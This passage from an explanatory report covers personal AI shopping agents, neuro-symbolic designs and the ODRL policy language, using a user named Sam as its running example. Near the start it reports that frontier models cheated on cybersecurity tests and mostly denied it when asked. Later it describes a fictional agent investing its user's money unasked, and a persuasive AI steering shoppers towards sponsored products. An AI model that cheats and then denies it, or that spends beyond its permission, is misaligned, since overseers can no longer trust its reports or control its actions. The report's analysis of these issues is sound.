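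The test is therefore good evidence of what a model does when a harmful shortcut is available, but it provides little evidence of how often one comes up in a grocery order. The 62.8% figure is not an estimate of the share of Sam's orders that would go wrong.

A low score doesn't settle the matter either, because the rate may change with the kind of task. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The denials would worry Sam more than the cheating, because most of what he knows about his agent's actions comes from the agent itself.

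### Choosing what to buy

A request for "a decent olive oil" leaves an agent more to decide than a request for "two yellow peppers." In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what drives such choices. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a user with no particular requirements. For each of eight product categories, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, changing prices and ratings, and assigning labels at random so that product quality could not explain any effect the labels had.

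Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model of choice to separate these influences. It gives each product a score, *U*, by adding up contributions from its price, rating, position and labels. The probability that the agent picks a product is exp(*U*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of being picked by about 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time is then chosen 24.3% of the time. The table gives the new probability for the same product after each of three changes.

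| Model | "Sponsored" label | "Overall Pick" label | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 16.0% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as advertisements, which is good for Sam. The effect of the "Overall Pick" label is more worrying, because the shop awards it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label offset a 138% higher price. A shop could steer Sam's agent towards expensive products without paying the agent's provider, so a law against commissions wouldn't prevent this.

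A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page, so giving agents an API would not remove it.

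The agents did well when the user's wishes were clear, and the newest models almost never got a requested brand, colour or budget wrong. But they sometimes missed small advantages between otherwise identical products. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest one about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 higher in 28.7% of trials.

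Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

The study did not include human shoppers, who also tend to favour whatever is at the top. It tested models from 2025, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the research switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Such changes are also a problem for users, because Sam's agent could start buying different olive oil after an update he never heard about.

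Agents may also influence what their users choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive AI got people to choose sponsored e-books much more often than an ordinary search page did. When the researchers let participants swap their book for a dollar, they found no significant difference between the groups, so the experiments didn't show that the AI left people with books they valued less.

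### Dealing with other agents

Shops may soon have agents of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from a Microsoft team, simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals from restaurants' agents. Its larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants, all fictional. A customer's benefit from an order was *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is what the right meal is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. If the right meal is worth $40 to a customer, getting it for $18 yields a benefit of $22, while a $12 meal without a required dish yields a loss of $12.

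When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they could see.

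The agents also rarely compared offers. In a separate test, they accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being last. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from better food or lower prices. Sam could tell his agent to collect three offers before it decides, but the "ignore position" experiment suggests that an instruction alone may not be enough.

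Agents also run into problems when they bargain over price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronics and homes, and every model played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

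The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds for newer models, paying for a better agent won't help Sam much against a shop whose agent bargains well.

Zhu and colleagues also found buyers that exceeded their budgets, paid more than the retail price, or got stuck in unproductive negotiations. Agents with larger budgets gave in more readily, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. Sam's rule that the agent may spend up to 60 euros could therefore lead it to pay more than necessary, although the models tested are old now and supermarkets don't usually haggle. It might be better to keep the limit out of the model's input and have separate software check the final price, which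 would also catch overspending.

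## How do designs that combine neural and symbolic reasoning work?

A program that compares the price of Sam's basket with 60 euros is a simple example of symbolic software. It applies an explicit rule to an explicit fact, such as a total of 45 euros, so anyone who has both can check the answer. A language model is neural software. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, and it is very hard to identify a particular fact or rule in those numbers. Hybrid designs, also called neuro-symbolic, combine the two. Typically, a language model reads pages and suggests actions, while a symbolic part stores facts and applies rules to them.

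### What is each part good at?

Language models handle unfamiliar material well, such as a new supermarket page or a request for "something like green peppers", because they learn more concepts from text than any developer could define by hand. However, these concepts are vague and sometimes inconsistent, according to Wright in *Here's Charlie!*. A model's answers may also contain different facts in different conversations because they depend on the context. Even if a model is almost always right, its next answer isn't guaranteed to be correct.

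A symbolic reasoner derives new statements from those that people or programs have already written down. Suppose Sam's knowledge graph and the supermarket's product data contain four facts:

- Jane is a guest at the dinner.
- Jane is allergic to shellfish.
- This curry paste contains shrimp.
- Shrimp are shellfish.

A rule for the dinner might look like this:

guest(*p*) ∧ allergic(*p*, *c*) ∧ contains(*x*, *i*) ∧ is-a(*i*, *c*) → unsuitable(*x*)

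In words, if a guest *p* is allergic to a class of food *c*, and product *x* contains an ingredient *i* from that class, the product is unsuitable. The reasoner substitutes Jane for *p*, shellfish for *c*, the paste for *x* and shrimp for *i*, and concludes that the paste is unsuitable. It reaches the same conclusion every time, and Jane could follow the argument.

If nobody has entered the paste's ingredients, the reasoner cannot determine whether it contains shellfish. An agent that buys any product the reasoner hasn't ruled out would buy the paste, even though it might be unsafe. A more careful agent would require evidence that a product contains no shellfish, but it would reject many harmless products with incomplete data.

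Writing everything down is also a lot of work. In Wright's example of temperature, somebody has to define degrees Celsius and supply the rule for converting them to Fahrenheit, and a developer still has to write the code that reads the thermometer.

In a hybrid design, the language model can supply some of the missing statements. If the label lists "kapi", the model can recognize it as Thai shrimp paste and add the statement that the product contains shrimp. The reasoner then draws a logically valid conclusion from a statement that is only probably right. If the model overlooks the word and records the product as free of shellfish, the reasoner will apply its rules correctly and still approve the product.

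Researchers often compare the neural part to fast, intuitive human thinking and the symbolic part to slow, deliberate thinking, as in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2025). The comparison is loose, since current language models also work through problems step by step. For trust and accountability, it matters more that other people can check the symbolic part's conclusions.

### "Hybrid" before language models

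In older work on agents, "hybrid" meant something else. Kirrane (2021), in *Intelligent Software Web Agents*, proposed a hybrid architecture for agents like Pete's and Lucy's, in which one component reacts quickly and another deliberates. Both work on explicit facts and rules, so neither is neural in the sense used here. The architecture has five main components:

- The *interface* connects the agent to people through web pages and to other agents through web services.
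- The *reactive component* applies condition-action rules, such as "if an item is out of stock, ask Sam". It can also remember earlier events, and it needs a way to resolve conflicts when two rules call for different actions.
- The *deliberative component* combines a knowledge base, a goal and a reasoning engine. A utility function scores the options by the user's preferences, for example when a cheaper shop delivers later.
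- The *learning component* suggests new things to try, scores the results against a fixed standard and adjusts the agent's behaviour.
- The *controller* plans the work and coordinates the other components.

Some agents need only part of such a design. An agent that only looks up a prescription for Lucy's mother doesn't need to learn, but Lucy's own agent has to compare several diaries with a list of clinics.

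Kirrane then compared each component with the available standards and research, and found many standards for exchanging data and describing web services but none for encoding an agent's goals. Standards bodies had also not yet considered how agents learn. Language models have since filled the gap for goals in a way the architecture didn't provide for, because Sam can now state his goal in an ordinary sentence. The condition-action rules are still useful, because a limit of 60 euros shouldn't depend on how a model interprets a page.

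### Charlie

Berners-Lee (2017), in *Charlie works for Bob*, imagined a more personal agent. Charlie is an AI that works for Bob "legally, ethically and algorithmically". While Bob exercises, Charlie goes over his day, presents a recipe for his vegan guests, and proposes buying the food from three shops to save 12%. Berners-Lee argues that trust and usefulness reinforce each other. Bob trusts Charlie because it works for him, so he gives it his financial, health and social data. Charlie does a better job with this data, so Bob trusts it more.

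This cycle would also work for a disloyal agent that was good at its job. Charlie mentions having invested a little money in a start-up, mainly to give Bob something in common with his mother-in-law. Bob doesn't object, but many users would. Permission to read someone's bank statements should not imply permission to spend the money, and the dialogue has no mechanism for separating the two.

Berners-Lee's company Inrupt is now developing Charlie as a product. Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) describes it as a layer between a vault of personal data and whichever language model the user prefers. Charlie selects the data a request needs, removes anything that identifies the user, and then slightly alters the rest so that the model gets only an approximate picture.

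This could work for Sam's glucose limit, since a model that received 175 mg/dL instead of 180 would suggest much the same recipes. Jane's allergy is harder to blur, because a model that received "nuts" instead of "shellfish" might suggest a prawn curry. The method also protects Sam only from the company that runs the model, and the supermarket still needs his real address.

Inrupt plans to offer Charlie through organizations such as banks, phone companies and retailers. So Sam could end up sending a supermarket's version of Charlie to do his shopping, which would bring back the conflicts of interest that the vault is supposed to avoid.

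### Discuss, then transact

Wright's proposal says more about what the symbolic part should do. Bonatti and colleagues, who include Wright, call it "discuss then transact". Agents first negotiate in ordinary language, then confirm the result as structured data, meaning data with fixed fields and defined meanings. Wright presented a working demonstration in November 2024, in which two agents arrange a meeting for their users, Jun and Nigel:

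1. Jun asks for a meeting with Nigel next week. A language model identifies Nigel from a set of known profiles and selects the part of Jun's knowledge graph that the task needs.
2. A rule engine finds the policies that apply to this data. If they don't allow Nigel to read it, Jun's agent asks her for permission.
3. The language model writes a message explaining the task. Jun's agent sends it with her calendar, which is structured and carries a digital signature.
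4. Nigel's agent treats the calendar as true, because Nigel has told it that Jun is a reliable source.
5. A language model proposes a time. Rules then check that it doesn't clash with anything and that Nigel has confirmed it if necessary.
6. Nigel's agent returns the proposal as structured data. Jun's agent checks it against her calendar before adding the meeting.

The language model carries out most of the task, but it can't release data or add a meeting unless a rule allows it. The rules don't prevent every mistake. If Jun lets Nigel see her whole calendar, no rule will stop the model from sending all of it when one afternoon would have been enough. The demonstration also treats trust crudely, since Nigel's agent accepts what Jun says on every topic. Wright wants finer settings, such as trusting an airline about flight times but not about medical data. Sam's agent could similarly trust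 the supermarket about its stock and Jane's agent about coriander.

Structured data is useful at the end of a discussion between agents because ordinary language is often ambiguous. As Wright points out, "10 o'clock" on a flight booking could mean morning or evening. Sam's agent and a supermarket's agent could discuss in ordinary language whether yellow peppers suit a green curry. The order would then specify two yellow peppers, their price, a delivery between 18:30 and 19:00, and a curry paste without shellfish. If the model misunderstood Sam during the discussion, the order will be wrong despite being precise, so Sam should see the final order and not just a friendly summary of the conversation.

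In *Semi-Autonomous Agents at Web Scale*, Wright also wants agents to agree on how each side may use data before they exchange it. If the terms are structured, software can follow them automatically, and it is clear who is at fault when somebody breaks them. Wright says compliance is guaranteed only for systems that aren't malicious. A dishonest supermarket could still sell the allergy data, but Sam could point to the specific term it broke.

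### Sam's order in the 2025 design

Bonatti and colleagues propose the Computer-Using Personal Agent as a compromise between giving an agent all of a user's data and giving it none. The data is stored in a personal knowledge graph outside the language model, with policies on who may use each part and for what. Software called a policy engine applies these policies, so it can withhold Sam's glucose readings from a shop while releasing his address.

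The table follows Sam's dinner through this design, with the three rules added earlier. Bonatti and colleagues don't assign every step to a component, so some of the assignments are inferred from what each component can do.

| Step | Language model | Graph and rules | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the cooking time | Suggests a limit of one hour | Supply his working hours and commute | Agrees |
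| Finding recipes | Reads recipe pages and extracts ingredients | Exclude shellfish and flag high glucose values | Has already set the limits |
| Asking Jane's agent | Writes the message | Have no rule about sending the glucose flags | Requests the exchange |
| Choosing a dish | Suggests cauliflower rice | Flag the glycaemic index of 78 | Insists on jasmine rice |
| Ordering ingredients | Finds products and suggests yellow peppers | Release the address and allergy, and check the total | Accepts the peppers and confirms |
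| Ordering antacids | Finds a product | Have no rule about this disclosure | Requests the order |
| Recording the heartburn | Turns his remark into a statement | Store the statement | Requests the record |

None of Sam's rules covers the message to Jane's agent or the antacids, so the policy engine needs a default for such cases. If the default is to allow, Jane may learn about Sam's condition by accident. If the default is to refuse, the agent will have to ask Sam more often.

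The rules also leave the language model with a lot of influence. They can exclude a curry paste with shrimp, but they don't determine which of the remaining pastes is best. If the total stays under 60 euros, an "Overall Pick" label could still sway the agent towards an expensive paste, as it did in the experiments by Allouah and colleagues.

Some of the facts are uncertain too. The agent can look up a food's glycaemic index in a database, but Sam's blood glucose after dinner also depends on his body and how much he eats. Comparing a predicted value with his doctor's limit of 180 mg/dL is simple arithmetic, but the prediction may be quite inaccurate.

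Bonatti and colleagues warn that an agent shouldn't learn from one-off events, for example by assuming that Thai food always gives Sam heartburn. An explicit graph can store "Sam had heartburn after green curry on Friday" without turning it into a general rule, and Sam can later find the statement and delete it.

Bonatti and colleagues hope that such agents will also warn their users about less obvious risks. A supermarket that learns of a customer's severe allergy might sell the information, which could raise the customer's life insurance premiums. The supermarket would probably attach Jane's allergy to Sam's account, so his premiums might rise. Stating in the order that a guest has the allergy would reduce this risk without identifying Jane.

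The proposal ends with a roadmap in three stages:

1. Existing browser agents gain access to a personal knowledge graph, which could start with the data that users already type into forms.
2. Agents send requests to websites directly, without relying on an image of the page.
3. Agents form networks and complete tasks for several users, as Sam's and Jane's agents do.

Gemini Spark and Shopify's checkout tools already cover parts of the first two stages, although Google's service is not a graph that the user controls. The third stage is furthest away because it also needs agents that can establish who they are dealing with.

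### Which of these designs exist?

Nobody had built Kirrane's architecture, the 2017 Charlie or the Computer-Using Personal Agent when they were proposed. Wright's calendar agents run, but the published demonstration includes no measurements. Inrupt had still not released its product in June 2026, and its *Meet Charlie* invites people to sign up as early testers.

*The EpisTwin* (Servedio, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to a tested personal knowledge graph. EpisTwin is designed to answer questions that involve several apps, such as "Did Sarah Green call me before or after I arrived at work today?" The answer might require a call log, a calendar and a photo taken at the office.

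EpisTwin first builds the graph. Ordinary code converts metadata, such as the time a photo was taken, into statements. Language models describe the images and extract further statements from text. A clustering algorithm then groups related items, such as an alarm and the football match it was set for, and a language model summarizes each group.

When EpisTwin receives a question, an agent retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model writes an answer from it. The agent then judges whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, and the missing detail might be in a picture, another model examines the original image. EpisTwin uses the details from the image only for the current session, so temporary information doesn't clutter the graph.

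The symbolic part does less here than in Wright's demonstration. It organizes the data and helps retrieve it, but language models write and assess the answers, and no independent rule checks the result. The graph's main advantage is that a user can permanently delete a fact from it, which is very difficult once a model has learned the fact in training. But the tested version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer questions, and deleting a fact from the graph doesn't delete copies that another company has already received.

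Servedio and colleagues tested EpisTwin on 71 invented items of personal data, with 100 questions and reference answers. Four language models graded its answers from 1 to 5, and on average they gave 87% of them a 4 or a 5. This is encouraging for a first test, but it is weak evidence for the design:

- No other system answered the same questions. A current model could perhaps have read all 71 items at once and done as well without a graph.
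- Only five questions involved more than two apps, although combining scattered data is EpisTwin's main purpose.
- Two of the four graders, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS, also have counterparts inside EpisTwin. Qwen3-32B gave the most good grades, at 92%, but GPT-OSS gave only 84%, so there is no clear pattern of favouritism.
- EpisTwin only answers questions. The test provides no evidence about how it would handle a checkout page or a rule against disclosing data.

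In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) compared business agents with and without an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field. The ontology covered the agent's role, its industry and the company's procedures. In 1,800 runs across five industries and three language models, agents with the ontology used industry measures more accurately and kept to their roles better. The benefit was about twice as large for Vietnamese industries, which the models knew less about. This is promising for personal agents, because general training doesn't give a model facts about its user, such as their allergies.

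But the ontology only affected what the models received. Tuan and Sanyal propose checking the models' output against the same definitions, which their platform did not yet do. A platform like theirs could tell the model about Sam's allergy but would not check the basket before the agent pays. Telling the model makes it less likely to choose a dangerous paste, but only a check can stop the order if it chooses one anyway.

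Reviews of the wider field suggest that researchers have focused less on explanation and trust than on performance. Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Science Review*, examined 178 papers on neuro-symbolic agents from 2020 to November 2025. They report that 28% dealt with explainability and only 5% with systems that monitor and adjust their own reasoning.

These percentages call for some caution because they are identical to those in the earlier review by Colelough and Regli, which covered neuro-symbolic AI in general up to 2024. Both reviews also report starting with 1,428 papers, removing 641 duplicates and arriving at 392 candidates. Two separate searches are very unlikely to match so exactly, especially when they cover different periods and use different search terms. Colelough and Regli base their 28% on a stated count, with 44 of 158 papers addressing explainability and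 trustworthiness. The figure is therefore safer as a description of the general field than of agents.

The label "neuro-symbolic" is also broad. Hakim and colleagues list under it Reflexion, in which a language model criticizes its own attempts, and MetaGPT, in which several language models divide up a project. Yet in their own comparison of features, they mark both as lacking symbolic reasoning. A provider could call its agent neuro-symbolic even if it has no rule to stop a bad order.

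Outsiders often can't test the systems either. Colelough and Regli excluded 225 of their 392 candidate papers because they found no public code.

### Will better models make the symbolic part unnecessary?

Sceptics of symbolic methods have long argued that enough data will solve the problems those methods were meant to solve. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 IJCAI survey, acknowledges that the success of neural systems has raised doubts about whether neuro-symbolic ones can compete. Colelough and Regli quote a well-known reply to the sceptics: "You can't get to the moon by climbing successively taller trees."

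Recent history mostly supports the sceptics. Language models made much of the Semantic Web's annotation unnecessary, and they have taken over parts of Kirrane's architecture. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that large models still struggle to reason reliably. But models have improved so quickly that an argument based on their current weaknesses may soon be out of date. If the symbolic part were only there to correct bad reasoning, a good enough model could replace it.

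A stronger argument for the symbolic part is that outsiders need something they can check without trusting the model, such as a signed spending limit or a list of ingredients. They would need this even if Sam's model never made a mistake. Sam could learn to rely on such a model after a year of perfect orders, but the supermarket sees only one order from a stranger, and Jane sees only one dinner. They don't know which model Sam uses, what instructions it received or whether somebody has tampered with it. The model could explain itself, but a faulty or dishonest one could write an equally convincing explanation.

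A very capable model could write a proof that its order follows Sam's rules, but the supermarket would still need symbolic software to check the proof. This software could be much simpler than the model, and therefore easier for other people to inspect.

This argument also has limits, because a valid proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain facts and rules. It can't show that the label was accurate or that the rules match what Sam wants. The argument also supports a smaller symbolic part than some of these designs include. Permissions, spending limits and final orders should be explicit because other people may need to check them, but the choice between two curry recipes can stay with the model and Sam. Better models would misread fewer labels and misunderstand fewer requests, so the checks would start from more accurate facts.

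## How can a user's rules be written so that software can check them?

Sam gave his agent three rules in ordinary sentences. A language model can read them, but a policy engine needs them written as conditions that it can check against an action one by one.

A permission allows an action without requiring it, a prohibition forbids an action, and an obligation requires one. Sam permits his agent to spend up to 60 euros without asking and to tell the grocer about the allergy. He prohibits it from giving any shop his glucose readings. He hasn't set any obligations yet, but "send me the receipt after every order" would be one.

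A user's rules can be written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since February 2018. ODRL grew out of efforts to control what buyers could do with digital music and films, and organizations now also use it for sharing data. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (Iannella and Villata, 2018) defines a rule as a link between an action and an asset, such as a film or a set of health records. A rule can also name the parties involved and add constraints, such as a date or a maximum price. A permission can carry a duty, such as paying five euros before playing a song. A prohibition can carry a remedy for violating it, such as anonymizing a dataset that somebody indexed without permission.

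Sam is unlikely to write ODRL himself. In ODRL's usual file format, his spending limit alone requires a left operand ("payAmount"), an operator ("lteq", for "less than or equal to"), a right operand ("60.00") and a web address that identifies the euro. *An ODRL Profile to join them all for Data Spaces* (2026), a presentation from the European data-sharing initiative Gaia-X, describes ODRL in its standard data format as "NOT for normal Humans" and proposes a shorter notation with arrows.

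### What does a policy engine do?

The report of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, by Domingue and colleagues, defines four tasks:

- **Policy generation** translates between ordinary language and a formal language. It includes writing a formal rule from Sam's sentence and explaining an existing formal rule to him.
- **Policy activation** selects the rules that are relevant to the current situation. A rule about weekday deliveries is not active on a Saturday.
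- **Policy evaluation** decides whether the situation violates a rule.
- **Policy enforcement** works out what would have to change to end the violation. If the basket costs 66 euros, removing a seven-euro dessert would do.

Enforcement in this sense means repairing a violation, and some violations can't be repaired. The agent can take a dessert out of the basket, but it can't undo the disclosure of a glucose reading to a shop. So it matters when the engine checks an action, and Domingue and colleagues distinguish four moments for doing so.

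| Moment | How the check works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intending | The agent asks the engine before it acts | May it tell the supermarket about the allergy? |
| Attempting | The engine checks an action before letting it take effect | The agent tries to pay for a 66-euro basket |
| Monitoring | The engine keeps checking while agents act | The agent places a third order in one evening |
| Auditing | Somebody checks a record afterwards | Sam reviews last month's orders |

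An agent that never asks would avoid the first check but not the second, as long as all its actions must pass through the engine. The engine must also keep old versions of the rules, because an audit has to apply the rules that were active when the agent acted. If Sam lowers his limit to 40 euros next week, today's 45-euro order is still fine.

### Sam's rules in formal notation

Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, treat a rule as a set of conditions and an agent's history as a table of events. A rule matches an event if the event meets every condition. In a simplified version of their notation, Sam's rules look like this:

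P₁: permit (actor = agent ∧ action = pay ∧ amount ≤ 60)

P₂: permit (actor = agent ∧ action = disclose ∧ data = allergy ∧ recipient = grocer)

F₁: forbid (actor = agent ∧ action = disclose ∧ data = glucose readings ∧ recipient is a shop)

A history violates the policy if it contains an event that no permission matches, or one that a prohibition matches. It also violates the policy if no event matches an obligation, but Sam has none. For his three rules, the test is therefore:

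violation ⇔ there is an event *e* such that (¬P₁(*e*) ∧ ¬P₂(*e*)) ∨ F₁(*e*)

Suppose the agent pays the supermarket 45 euros, and then tries to send it Sam's glucose readings.

| Rule | Paying 45 euros | Sending the glucose readings |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Matches, since 45 ≤ 60 | No match, since the action isn't a payment |
| P₂ | No match | No match, since the data isn't the allergy |
| F₁ | No match | Matches, since a supermarket is a shop |
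| Result | Allowed | Forbidden |

No permission covers the disclosure, and Sam's prohibition F₁ forbids it. Salas and colleagues forbid everything that no rule permits, so the readings would have stayed private even without F₁. The prohibition only makes a difference if Sam later grants a broad permission that includes the readings.

A condition counts as false when the information needed to check it is missing, and this isn't always safe. If the checkout page doesn't show a total, "amount ≤ 60" counts as false, so P₁ doesn't match and the agent can't pay, which is the safe result. But if the engine doesn't know what kind of business a recipient is, "recipient is a shop" also counts as false, so F₁ doesn't match and fails to protect the readings.

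Each of these tests is an ordinary database query, which a computer can run quickly and repeat exactly. People apply the tests less reliably. In one worked example, Salas and colleagues report a violation that their own definition doesn't support, because they confuse Alice printing a picture with Alice printing a book.

### Conflicts, gaps and exceptions

Suppose Sam adds that the agent may give the grocer any health data that helps with substitutions. His glucose readings then match both this permission and the prohibition F₁. ODRL has three settings for such conflicts. The first lets permissions override prohibitions, which would release the readings. The second does the reverse and protects them. The third, which is the default, voids the entire policy, including the 60-euro limit and the allergy rule. Sam would need to change the default, and the second setting is the sensible choice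 because he can grant a permission later but can't take back a disclosure.

As with the antacids, the engine needs a default for actions that no rule mentions. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth point out in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* that ODRL has no setting for this. Salas and colleagues forbid such actions, so under their default Sam's three rules wouldn't even let the agent tell the supermarket where to deliver.

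A rule can allow for exceptions if somebody thinks of them in advance. A pharmacy is a shop, but Sam might want his pharmacist to see his glucose readings. Under the definition by Salas and colleagues, a permission can't override a prohibition, so adding "the pharmacy may see the readings" would have no effect. Sam has to narrow the prohibition, F₁, by adding the condition "recipient ≠ pharmacy".

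Nobody thinks of every exception, though. Domingue and colleagues give the example of employees who order equipment before a manager has approved the purchase. Companies discourage this but can't ban it completely, because sometimes no manager is available. They note that people usually handle exceptions to travel expense rules case by case, and that a policy language would need to support this. Similarly, Sam's agent would ask him about a 62-euro basket instead of cancelling dinner.

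### What about words like "reasonable"?

If Sam had told his agent to spend "a reasonable amount", the engine would have no limit to compare with 45 euros. In the travel expenses example, Domingue and colleagues separate the rule, such as a ban on excessive expenses, from the definition of its terms, such as what counts as excessive. Sam could likewise define "reasonable" as up to 60 euros, or as no more than 20% above his average order. An engine can check either definition, but both lose some of the word's meaning. The 60-euro limit, for example, would block 65 euros for a dinner for six, which might be reasonable, and allow 55 euros for a bottle of fish sauce, which would not be.

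A language model could instead judge the amount and pass "reasonable: yes" to the engine. This keeps the flexibility of the word, but the engine then checks only that the model approved the amount. Combining the model's judgment with a fixed limit of 60 euros that applies regardless of its answer may work better.

### Jane's allergy

An ODRL rule can name the party that issues it and the party that receives it. Sam issues P₂, but the allergy is Jane's. The engine can confirm that Sam allowed the disclosure, but not that he was entitled to. The core standard doesn't require a role for the person the data describes, although it lets communities define additional roles.

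Jane's agent could attach her own policy to the information about her allergy, and Sam's agent could then act only where both policies allow it. Combining policies from different sources is a general problem for agents on the Web. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who is registered at a clinic in one country and wants a vaccination in another. To decide whether he is eligible, software may have to combine several policies and resolve the inconsistencies between them.

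Salas and colleagues address part of this problem by comparing two policies before any data moves. A request conflicts with the data owner's policy if some possible history would satisfy the request but violate the owner's policy. Suppose Jane lets Sam tell a grocer that "a guest" is allergic to shellfish, but Sam's policy would also let his agent give her name. A history in which the agent names her satisfies his policy but violates hers, so the policies conflict. Salas and colleagues have built a simpler version of this test, which a project on data marketplaces uses in negotiations. The test can help Jane only if she attaches a policy to the information about her allergy, and she probably just told Sam in conversation.

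### What happens after the data has left?

Traditional access control decides whether somebody may obtain data, while usage control also applies as they use it and afterwards. Domingue and colleagues explain that usage control can impose obligations and withdraw access when circumstances change. For example, a rule might allow the supermarket to consult the allergy information until it has delivered the food, but not to use it for advertising.

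As Wright proposed, Sam's agent can agree on such terms with the supermarket before disclosing anything. But once the supermarket has a copy of Sam's data, Sam's engine can't track what happens to it. At Dagstuhl, Piero Bonatti, a computer scientist at the University of Naples, listed enforcing restrictions after disclosure as one of the unsolved challenges.

An audit may not reveal a breach either, because Salas and colleagues assume that an event missing from the record didn't happen. A supermarket that sold the allergy data without recording the sale would therefore pass the audit.

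ODRL also makes it hard to write one of the most useful terms, permission to store data on condition that it is deleted later. Sam might let the supermarket store the allergy information if the supermarket deletes it within a month. But the standard describes a duty attached to a permission as a precondition, so on a literal reading the supermarket would have to delete the data before storing it.

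### Would two engines reach the same verdict?

The deletion problem is an example of a broader one. In a talk included in the report by Domingue and colleagues, Bonatti warned that some increasingly popular policy languages lack a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each expression means. Two parties can then read the same policy differently, and one may be penalized for breaking a rule it thought it was following.

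A rule similar to one in the standard could let a listener play a song if they fulfil a duty to pay five euros. Suppose the duty has the constraint "Sunday". A draft by W3C's ODRL community group treats the duty as inactive except on Sundays, so the listener may play the song for free on a Tuesday. Under the standard's text, a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied. Taken literally, that text makes the duty impossible to fulfil on a Tuesday, so the listener can't play the song that day even after paying.

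The complaint is much older than the current standard. Pucella and Weissman (2006), in *A Formal Foundation for ODRL*, wrote that agreements in an early version were open to interpretation, and proposed translating them into logic. Later versions changed the language, and other researchers proposed their own definitions. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth (2025), in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, defined the main features of the current version. Salas and colleagues published their definition based on database queries a few months later.

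These two definitions settle many ambiguities, but sometimes in different ways. Suppose Sam's policy obliges the diners to approve the menu. Under Bonatti and colleagues' definition, every diner has to approve it. Under Salas and colleagues' definition, one approval is enough, so Sam could approve a shrimp curry without Jane. Both readings are useful for some purposes, but Sam's and Jane's engines need to use the same one.

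There was still no official answer in July 2026, when W3C held a workshop in London on ODRL's future. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth presented seven open issues there, and *Towards ODRL 3.0* (Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues) also identified the lack of formal semantics as an obstacle to reliable automatic evaluation. The community group's draft works through many examples, but its section on the report an engine should produce reads "Pending to be written". ODRL's co-chair agrees that the language needs a semantic model. *A Future Path for ODRL* (Iannella, 2026) proposes a W3C working group that would run from January 2027 to December 2028, so an official definition may be two years away. An agent provider can avoid the problem by using one engine for everything, but not when Sam's agent sends a policy to a supermarket that uses a different engine.

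### How accurately do language models translate rules?

Since Sam won't write formal rules, a language model will probably write them for him. Three IBM researchers, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested a system that works in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a written policy into a logic program once, and creates a form that lists the facts the program needs. The logic allows default rules, which hold unless an exception applies.
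2. For each question, another language model fills in the form. It doesn't see the policy.
3. A solver, which is ordinary symbolic software, applies the program to the facts and returns a decision.

Nair and colleagues compared this with putting the whole policy in a model's prompt and asking the model for the decision. They used 300 questions on each of three topics: airline baggage fees, income tax and workplace conduct. They used another 216 on basketball transfers. The table shows the share of correct decisions for the largest and smallest of the four models that filled in the forms.

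| Policy | GPT-OSS 120B, prompt only | GPT-OSS 120B, with logic | Granite 4.1 8B, prompt only | Granite 4.1 8B, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
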